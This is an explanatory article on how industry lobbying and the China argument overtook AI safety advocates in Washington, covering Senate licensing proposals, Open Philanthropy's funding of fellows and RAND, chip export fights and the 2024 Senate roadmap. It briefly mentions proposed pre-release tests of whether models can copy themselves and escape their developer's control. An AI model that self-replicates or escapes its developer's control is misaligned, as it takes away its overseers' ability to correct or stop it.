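# How industry lobbyists and the China argument overtook AI safety advocates in Washington in 2024

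## What influence did AI safety advocates have in Washington before 2024?

AI safety advocates are people and groups who want policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. They gained influence in Washington during 2023. Senators of both parties proposed licences for AI developers, and a think tank that had received large grants from the advocates' main funder helped the White House draft its order on AI. By May 2024 they were losing influence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35* cites a Politico report from that month that IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules. The Senate's leaders on AI also published a roadmap that month instead of a bill.

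### The debate in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Congress was asking what to do about it. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should regulate companies like his. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records his proposal for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass set tests before release, such as tests of whether they can copy themselves and escape their developer's control, and outside experts would audit the results.

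Licensing, in this debate, means requiring developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI models. Altman proposed exempting start-ups, individual researchers and the open source community, and licensing only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. He said the easiest cutoff would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He preferred a cutoff based on what the model can do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent, though this would be harder to set.

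The Republican senator Lindsey Graham immediately liked the idea and compared it to licensing nuclear power plants. The Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker also supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. When Graham asked IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself.

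Two weeks later a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, brought existential risk into the news. This means the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The center's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* opens, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

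In September Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, announced a framework for a law. It set out principles but no statutory language (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register under a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Licences would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework also asked Congress to make AI companies liable for breaches of privacy and civil rights, and to prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal said on 12 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*).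 The next day Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, where technology executives and researchers briefed senators behind closed doors.

President Biden acted before Congress did. In his executive order of 30 October 2023, he directed NIST, the government's standards agency, to develop safety standards. He also required companies building very powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, but did not require them to ask permission.

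Senators were already citing China in these months, mostly as a reason for controls. Graham told Altman that regulation would never be right without "the China part of it", and the framework would have restricted exports of advanced models and hardware to China. Opponents of safety rules later took up the China argument, the claim that strict American rules would give China the lead in AI.

### What Politico found

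Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded some of this activity. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the foundation, which has close links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with evidence and argument. Many EA donors fund work on AI risk. On 13 October 2023, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

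The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022 and gave nearly $3 million for its first cohort. Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had one who came straight from OpenAI. Photographs show at least two fellows at the first Insight Forum. This was all legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work on Capitol Hill or in federal agencies.

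The fellows' role in writing legislation is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy promised on a web page that they would help in "drafting legislation", but Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. The programme kept growing. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices.

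Open Philanthropy was not the only outside funder of congressional staff. In December, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay AI staffers in Congress through a science nonprofit, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reported that the arrangement involved five companies and six Senate fellows. It was smaller than Horizon's program but relied on the same practice, and the companies funding it had a much more obvious commercial stake.

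The RAND Corporation, one of the country's oldest think tanks, was the advocates' best-documented route into policy. Open Philanthropy granted RAND $5.5 million for AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, both to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. It gave another $10.5 million in October for policy training, a China research centre and other projects, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). The three grants total $26 million, well above the "more than $15 million" reported in Politico's articles.

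In the month of the first grant, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed to Bordelon that Alstott had sent the email and explained that the document was not yet final.

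Bordelon's article of mid-December is the main account of RAND's part in the executive order that followed, and a letter to Matheny from the Republican senator Ted Cruz, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, relays the findings. Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Cruz added that the order contains all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony that September. Cruz is a hostile source, and his letter treats the order as a plan for censorship. The drafts are much stronger evidence of RAND's influence than the overlap with the testimony, which proves little on its own because Alstott had recently worked in the White House and may have told senators what officials there already intended.

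RAND's spokesperson replied that its staff had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher told Politico, in remarks that the opinion site Liberty Nation quotes, that a think tank is running an "influence operation" when it is the first to propose key provisions instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities. Some RAND employees also complained at a meeting, and Bordelon obtained audio of it.

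The advocates shaped the order, but it contained reporting duties instead of the licences that Alstott had proposed in the spring. The next president could also revoke it, as a RAND paper warned in April 2024.

AI safety advocates turned to open lobbying last. In February 2024, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and had each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year. The Center for AI Policy wanted permits for "high-risk" systems, liability for severe harms, and regulators with the power to pause projects in an emergency. A press article reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali cites a lower figure from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, of $80,000 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm in all of 2023.

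Both sums are tiny by Washington standards. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about $17 million a quarter, more than eighty times what the two centers spent together, although the companies' total covers every issue they lobby on. The new lobbyists also could not count on their backers. The Center for AI Policy's director, Green-Lowe, later wrote that traditional donors had declined to keep the organisation going. The advocates' influence came mainly from grants and staff, on which they spent tens of millions of dollars.

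### The criticisms and the replies

Critics in Politico's articles accused the network of having a conflict of interest, drawing attention away from harms AI already causes, and promoting rules that would entrench the largest firms.

The conflict-of-interest charge starts from undisputed ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight concluded that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write its own rules.

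Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, called the idea of a financial motive misguided. He told Bordelon that the OpenAI grant bought no equity and that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices.

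Stretton's conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. No published document shows a fellow acting for Anthropic or OpenAI, and the two companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Altman asked for it, while the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners". A donor with firm views can also get what it wants without giving orders, by paying people who already agree.

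The complaint about disclosure is sounder. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that paying fellows through Horizon hid the source of the money. An August 2022 document partly supports him. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity", and it required no particular worldview. The document therefore does not prove that candidates were screened for their views, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Horizon was a neutral staffing service. The language about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's page. Some effective altruists who read the article thought it unfair to the movement, while others granted that the investments, the board seat and the marriage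 were reasonable to ask about.

The critics who raised present harms were mostly academics. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress gives a technology issue "one shot" before its attention moves on. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. Levine pointed to grantees who do not share Open Philanthropy's worries.

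It is plausible that the focus on existential risk drew attention away from other AI issues, and the laws that Congress did not write cannot show whether it did. But the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the proposal in which the advocates' favoured policy of licensing got furthest, also covered privacy, civil rights and deepfakes. Bordelon's complaint was subtler. He told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy's grants made it hard to find policy thinkers willing to voice doubts on the record. His account is some evidence, but it rests on a reporter's conversations that outsiders cannot check.

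Critics also made a harsher charge, that the talk of catastrophe was a deliberate distraction from rules that would cost technology companies money. They were guessing at motives, and Bordelon himself acknowledged that even critics considered most of the advocates "true believers".

The remaining issue was regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Raji argued that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden the firms with vast resources and leave start-ups alone, because start-ups build less dangerous systems.

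Neither side had a document that could settle this, because the answer depended on how Congress would write the law. Levine's reply works for a start-up that stays small. It works less well for a start-up that wants to catch up with OpenAI, because the start-up must cross the threshold with less money and fewer lawyers. The reply also assumes a narrow law, but the framework would have covered facial recognition and other high-risk uses, where many developers are small. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, had a particular reason to worry. A regulator can withdraw a company's licence but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and Alstott's proposal referred openly to a need to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. By December 2023, Bordelon was telling Schreckinger that Andreessen Horowitz and other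 venture capitalists had begun to object to licensing and to limits on open models.

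## Who lobbied against strict AI safety rules, and what did they argue?

IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch led the lobbying against strict AI safety rules in 2024. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Politico reported in May that these groups "have been pouring tens of millions of dollars" into blocking such rules and getting lawmakers "to worry about China instead". Several of them also argued that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead.

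The newsletter does not break down the money by company or year, and it is unclear whether the sum covers only registered lobbying or also advertising and grants. Nvidia's registered lobbying was probably a small part of it. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company spent $500,000 in 2023, up from $90,000 the year before. The newsletter also mentions no joint organisation or budget, so "campaign" is a loose word for companies and donors who wanted a similar result for different reasons. Its publisher was not neutral, because the center's own lobbying arm was working for the other side, as the newsletter discloses.

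### What each member stood to gain

Meta and IBM defended open-weight models. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a rule requiring a licence for each release would have affected it more than rivals that keep their models on their own servers. On 5 December 2023 the two companies launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, names Intel, Sony, Dell, AMD, Hugging Face, Yale and Cornell among the members. The members planned to develop common ways of evaluating models, fund research and work together on open models. IBM's head of research, Darío Gil, complained to Weiss that discussion of AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions", but did not name them.

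The alliance's projects were technical, but its launch was also part of a lobbying contest. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that both camps said they wanted regulation, and that each lobbied for rules that suited its own business. The timing mattered because the government had not yet decided how to treat open weights. Biden's executive order recognised their "substantial benefits to innovation", but warned that people who had a model's weights could remove its safeguards. It gave the commerce secretary until July 2024 to recommend a policy.

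Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for the specialised processors that companies use to train AI models, according to Goldman. Rules that slowed AI development would have reduced demand for these chips, and some proposals applied to the chips directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted to require "on-chip governance mechanisms", features built into a chip that could help enforce limits on who uses it and how. Politico described Nvidia's lobbyists as "badmouthing" the idea. The company had hired its first lobbyist only in late 2022.

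Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and profits when they grow large. The promised exemption for start-ups therefore gave the firm limited reassurance, because its most successful companies would grow too large to qualify.

Koch's network had less of a product to protect, but it opposes regulation in general and came out against licensing a year before Politico's report. In the week of Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, its advocacy group, Americans for Prosperity, published *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*. The group argued that existing agencies could already enforce existing law against AI companies, and that four of them, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, had just promised to do so. It also called licensing "a backhanded attempt to license speech", because officials could refuse a licence to a chatbot whose politics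 they disliked. It gave the example of GIPPR, a conservative rival to ChatGPT.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly called for regulation. But according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Time reported that in closed-door meetings they "tend to advocate for very permissive or voluntary regulations". The newsletter names no bill or meeting, so this is weak evidence about either company. The contrast between public and private positions is sharper for OpenAI, which had asked for licensing, than for Anthropic, whose co-founder had openly criticised licensing.

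### The China argument

The China argument depends on three premises: strict rules would slow American developers, China would not slow down equally, and losing the lead would be worse than the risks the rules reduce. Americans for Prosperity was already making this argument in 2023, when it warned that licensing would "allow China to further close the gap".

Americans for Prosperity cited Europe, which regulates more and has few of the largest technology firms, as evidence that regulation would slow American developers. The comparison is poor because the European Union had not yet passed its AI Act, which therefore cannot explain why Europe was behind. Altman's proposal was also narrower than the argument implies, since it covered only frontier models, whose developers could afford to comply.

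A defender can reply that the main burden is delay. A developer that needs permission before each release has to wait for the agency that grants it, and that agency did not yet exist. Licensing would therefore probably have slowed American companies somewhat. The claim that rules slow companies down is much weaker when applied to the reporting duties in Biden's order, which did not make anyone wait.

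The premise that China would not slow down equally is plausible, since American law does not bind Chinese companies. The best objection is that Washington could slow China by other means. Chinese developers wanted American chips, and since 2022 the Biden administration had required licences to export the most advanced ones. The United States could therefore regulate its own companies while holding back their Chinese competitors. The two governments also began talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

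Talks are a long way from an agreement, though, and export controls have gaps. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were also using advanced American chips remotely, in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. These gaps support the premise, but they are also a reason for stricter chip controls, which Nvidia opposed.

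The argument then depends on whether losing the lead is worse than the risk. Scott said at the same hearing, "Losing this race is not an option." He called AI a race for American sovereignty and dominance, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has said that the winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". AI safety advocates can answer that if nobody can control a sufficiently advanced system, it hardly matters which country builds it first, so a country that skips safety work to win the race would still lose.

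Those who make the China argument reply that American rules do nothing about an uncontrollable system built in China. If China takes the lead, the danger moves there, and the United States has less influence over how anyone handles it. This is a serious point, but it assumes the rules would make America lose its whole lead and not just part of it. A developer that is a year ahead and spends two months on tests is still ten months ahead. The China argument is therefore strong against rules that cause long delays when the race is close, but weak against a modest testing requirement. Those who used it rarely said how large they thought the lead was or how much a given rule would shrink it.

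The China argument is also partly at odds with IBM and Meta's support for open models. Chinese developers can download an open-weight American model as easily as anyone else, so publishing one gives away some of the lead that the argument is meant to protect. Supporters of open models can say that it is better for the world to build on American technology than on Chinese. They may be right, but they are then defining leadership as having the most users instead of the most capable systems.

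### The regulatory capture argument

The objection that licensing leads to regulatory capture does not depend on competition with China. Americans for Prosperity observed that Altman could easily recommend licences when OpenAI already had billions of dollars in backing. A smaller company, even one with a better product, would have a reason to stay small enough to avoid the rules.

IBM and Meta also accused their opponents of self-interest. IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, told O'Brien that the other camp was following "a classic regulatory capture approach of trying to raise fears about open-source innovation". He compared it to Microsoft's old resistance to open-source rivals of Windows and Office. IBM was an early supporter of one such rival, Linux, in the 1990s. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to write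 rules that favoured their own models. He also said doomsday talk was helping people who wanted to ban open research.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave some support for this in an April 2023 interview, when he acknowledged "near-term and commercial incentives against open source." But he also had a safety reason, that a future system might be powerful enough to set up its own biological laboratory. The two motives can coexist, and the commercial one does not disprove the danger.

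Time described OpenAI and Anthropic as pushing for permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. That counts against the accusation that they wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors. A company with that aim would push for strict rules in private, where it could shape the details, because permissive or voluntary rules are easier for everyone to meet. Meta and IBM, which made the accusation, could have paid for compliance more easily than almost any start-up they spoke for.

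Americans for Prosperity's version of the argument is better because it doesn't depend on the leading companies' motives. Licensing can entrench them even if they all sincerely fear catastrophe. But someone who accepts this could still support requiring only the largest developers to report safety tests.

### Nvidia and chip exports to China

Nvidia's record is the best test of how seriously the campaign took its own warning about China. The company repeatedly fought to sell China the chips that train frontier models, even though withholding them is the most direct way to keep China behind.

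After the 2022 controls, Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that also capped chip exports to most other countries, because China was obtaining chips through them. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and said it would "only weaken America's global competitiveness", Goldman reported. The Trump administration stopped exports of one of the weaker chips, the H20, in April 2025. It allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

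The next fight was over the GAIN AI Act, a proposal by Banks that would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate passed it in 2025, and its supporters tried to put it in the annual defence bill. Nvidia argued that the measure was unnecessary, because the company would never deprive American buyers, and that the measure would restrict global competition. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (3 December 2025) reported that lawmakers had left the proposal out of the defence bill.

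The sides in this fight differed from those in the debate over safety rules. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes AI safety advocates and China hawks working together against Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, also supported the bill, which would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers. But the White House lobbied against the bill too, so Nvidia was not solely responsible for its removal.

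Days later President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell its H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 allowing case-by-case licences, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Banks's office says the rule still adopted the main principles of GAIN AI, in a press release that WBIW published as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

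Huang defends licensed chip sales to China by arguing that they preserve American influence, while restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. They disagree partly about what leadership means. Huang's position makes sense if it means a share of the world's chip market, but little sense if it means having the most capable models, because the chips would help China train its own.

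So far the legal trade has been too small to prove either of them right. In July 2026 the Commerce Department's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The department has approved far more sales than that. It licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to send, according to committee records in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It is unclear how many arrived. If Chinese companies buy few H200s, the sales do little either to strengthen China or to keep it dependent on Nvidia.

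The campaign's members warned Congress about China while Nvidia, one of its leaders, worked to sell chips there. The evidence that Nvidia itself was hypocritical is weaker, because the Center for AI Safety's newsletter attributes the warning to the whole group and quotes no Nvidia statement of it. Scissors and Wong (2026) make a similar charge against the government in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, arguing that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China.

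In July 2026 senators added three new export measures to their version of the next defence bill. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI OVERWATCH Act, also by Banks, would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months and tighten the conditions for selling weaker ones. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location tracking, and exporters to tell the government if chips were diverted. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese manufacturers.

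The location requirement was close to what Nvidia's lobbyists had attacked in 2024, but it now had wide support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In September a trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to keep it out of the defence bill. The group argued that even the impression of more government control over American technology would make foreign customers distrust it. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition.

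The smuggling scandal then weakened Nvidia's position. Huang appeared before Scott's committee on 3 December 2026 to answer questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Nvidia had stopped selling to in June 2025, and about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. He denied giving her confidential information and said Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he also promoted Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own technology for locating its chips. That makes it harder to argue that tracking is unworkable, although a company can run its own system without accepting a legally required one.

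Scott backed the export measures for the first time on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Drawing partly on Bloomberg, Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the measures in the bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill as of 5 December. It would bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, which is one generation older.

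## Did the lobbying change what Congress did?

Lobbying probably helped keep licensing off Congress's agenda in 2024, but no published evidence shows that it changed a vote or the text of a bill. Industry clearly had far more lobbyists and lobbying money than AI safety advocates, but it is less clear that lawmakers changed their minds, because several of the most important ones had doubted strict rules since 2023. Congress also had other reasons to do nothing, and in 2024 it did not pass even an AI bill that industry liked.

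### Lobbyists and money

OpenSecrets counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023, as Henshall reported in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024). OpenSecrets finds them by searching lobbyists' quarterly disclosure forms for the words "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. An organisation that mentioned AI once therefore counted as much as one that lobbied on nothing else.

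Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Congress to regulate AI, counted lobbyists instead. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* lists 3,410 for 2023, more than double the year before. That figure counts each pairing of a client and a lobbyist, so someone who worked for both Apple and Oracle counts twice. There were 2,136 individual lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 85% of the pairings.

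That 85% is good evidence that Congress heard mostly from business, but it does not measure the campaign against safety rules. Public Citizen counted lobbying on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and technology companies made up only a fifth of the total. Intuit, which sells tax software, had more AI lobbyists than Microsoft. General Motors and a property insurers' association, which had little obvious reason to care whether OpenAI needed a licence, were also in the top ten.

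Public Citizen's follow-up two years later, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. It counted 6,110 pairings, 82% of them corporate. Its search added data centres, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier report's. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, IBM and Nvidia, the companies Politico had named in 2024, together had 166 of the pairings, less than 3%.

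Spending is harder to compare, because lobbying disclosures show each client's total, not the share spent on AI. The organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying of all kinds that year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the closest thing to a figure for AI alone, an estimate of almost $130 million for 2025.

The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each spent roughly $100,000 on lobbying per quarter at the end of 2023, or about $400,000 a year at that rate. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million, according to Henshall, which is at least 25 times as much. A company with a $10 million lobbying budget would match one of these safety groups by devoting 4% of it to AI, and would outspend the group five to one by devoting 20%. Outsiders don't know the real share, but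 it would have to be very small for the safety group to spend more on AI.

The disclosures also leave out much of what both sides spent on influence. They don't include Open Philanthropy's $26 million in grants to RAND, or advertising such as a trade association's $25 million campaign about good uses of AI, which came up in an interview for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024).

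The number of AI lobbyists grew fastest in 2023, the same year licensing won its most prominent support in the Senate, so the timing does not fit a simple pattern of more lobbyists leading to less regulation. Some companies probably hired lobbyists because they expected new rules. The lobbying may also have taken a year to have an effect, but the number of lobbyists cannot show that.

### Lieu and Obernolte

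Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is the best example of a lawmaker whose support for AI regulation seemed to weaken. In 2023 he expressed alarm about advanced AI, called for rules to prevent the worst outcomes and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. By May 2024 he was co-chair of the House's AI task force, and he told Politico he was not convinced Congress had to act immediately. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

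This falls short of a reversal, because someone can think the risk of extinction deserves priority and still not know what a law should forbid. Advocates had an answer to Lieu's question, since Altman had told senators a year earlier that a model might help someone create a new biological agent. But they could not point to a case in which this had happened. Nothing in the newsletter's account suggests that a lobbyist had changed Lieu's mind.

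Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the task force, had been asking the same question for a year. In spring 2023, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Obernolte told Fox News the following week that even these "deep thinkers" had no clear understanding of what they feared. He also rejected a proposal before the European Parliament to make AI developers apply for permits, because he thought it would pass the problem to officials who had no better idea what they were trying to prevent.

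Obernolte gave that interview before Altman asked the Senate for licensing and a year before Politico reported on the industry's campaign. His later statements are consistent with it. Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI* reports that when the task force first met in early 2024, its members discussed whether to create a broad licensing scheme or give existing regulators more power. Obernolte preferred existing regulators. Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him saying at a dinner that the European Union had got "way out over its skis". He wanted Congress to pass ten small AI bills a year instead of one large act. He was worried about privacy, disinformation and criminals using AI, and dismissed the idea of an army of evil robots.

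Obernolte defends this approach on the grounds that risk depends on use. At a 2026 conference covered in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Bipartisan Sector by Sector AI Regulation Is the Way Forward*, he argued that the same model might be unacceptably dangerous in a pacemaker and harmless in a video game. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews AI in medical devices, so it can judge the pacemaker. This is a good argument for most uses of AI, but it does not deal well with the danger AI safety advocates cared about most. A person who uses a general-purpose model to design a pathogen may never use a product that any agency regulates.

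Obernolte also used an argument that industry favoured. In WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), he warned that Apple and Google have plenty of lawyers, while heavy regulation could hurt "two guys trying to start the next Google in a garage". Lobbyists may have given him this argument or learned it from people like him. His 30 years running a small video game company are enough to explain why he found it convincing.

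### The Senate roadmap

On 15 May 2024, Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), after holding nine Insight Forums with more than 150 experts. Their most specific recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. The money would support research at government agencies and universities, chip design, and shared computing resources for researchers. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Release of the Roadmap*, Schumer called for the money as emergency funding "to secure America's dominance in AI".

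The senators were much vaguer about rules. They wanted committees to look for gaps in existing law and, "if necessary", place case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI. They did not propose licensing. The Hill reported that the roadmap seemed to avoid calls for new laws to regulate AI.

AI safety advocates still got some of what they wanted. The senators supported funding for the government's new AI Safety Institute and mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction. They also encouraged committees to explore ways of testing models before release and to assess the risks of AI with human-level abilities, according to *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024). But the committees could ignore these suggestions.

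Blumenthal and Hawley wrote the licensing framework of September 2023, and neither was in the Schumer group that produced the roadmap. So although the roadmap looks like a retreat from the framework, it is not evidence that the Senate as a whole had supported licensing and then abandoned it. FedScoop's *Schumer* records that Schumer had already made innovation his "North Star" by July 2023, when he spoke at an event with IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. He also said there that companies willing to adopt protections would come under huge pressure to drop them if their competitors did not adopt them. This is an argument for binding rules, so the roadmap's vagueness may reflect some loss of ambition on his part.

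Krishna praised the roadmap and promised IBM would "help bring this roadmap to life". The US Chamber of Commerce, which had more AI lobbyists than anyone else in 2023, also welcomed it. Richards (2024), then an executive there, wrote that many of the recommendations matched the Chamber's own long-standing ones, including research funding, visas for skilled workers and a search for gaps in existing law. The preference for regulating particular uses also matched what IBM had told the Senate a year earlier.

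These matches are consistent with industry influence, but they are weak evidence of it. Universities also want research money, and the $32 billion figure came from a recommendation in the final report of the federal National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

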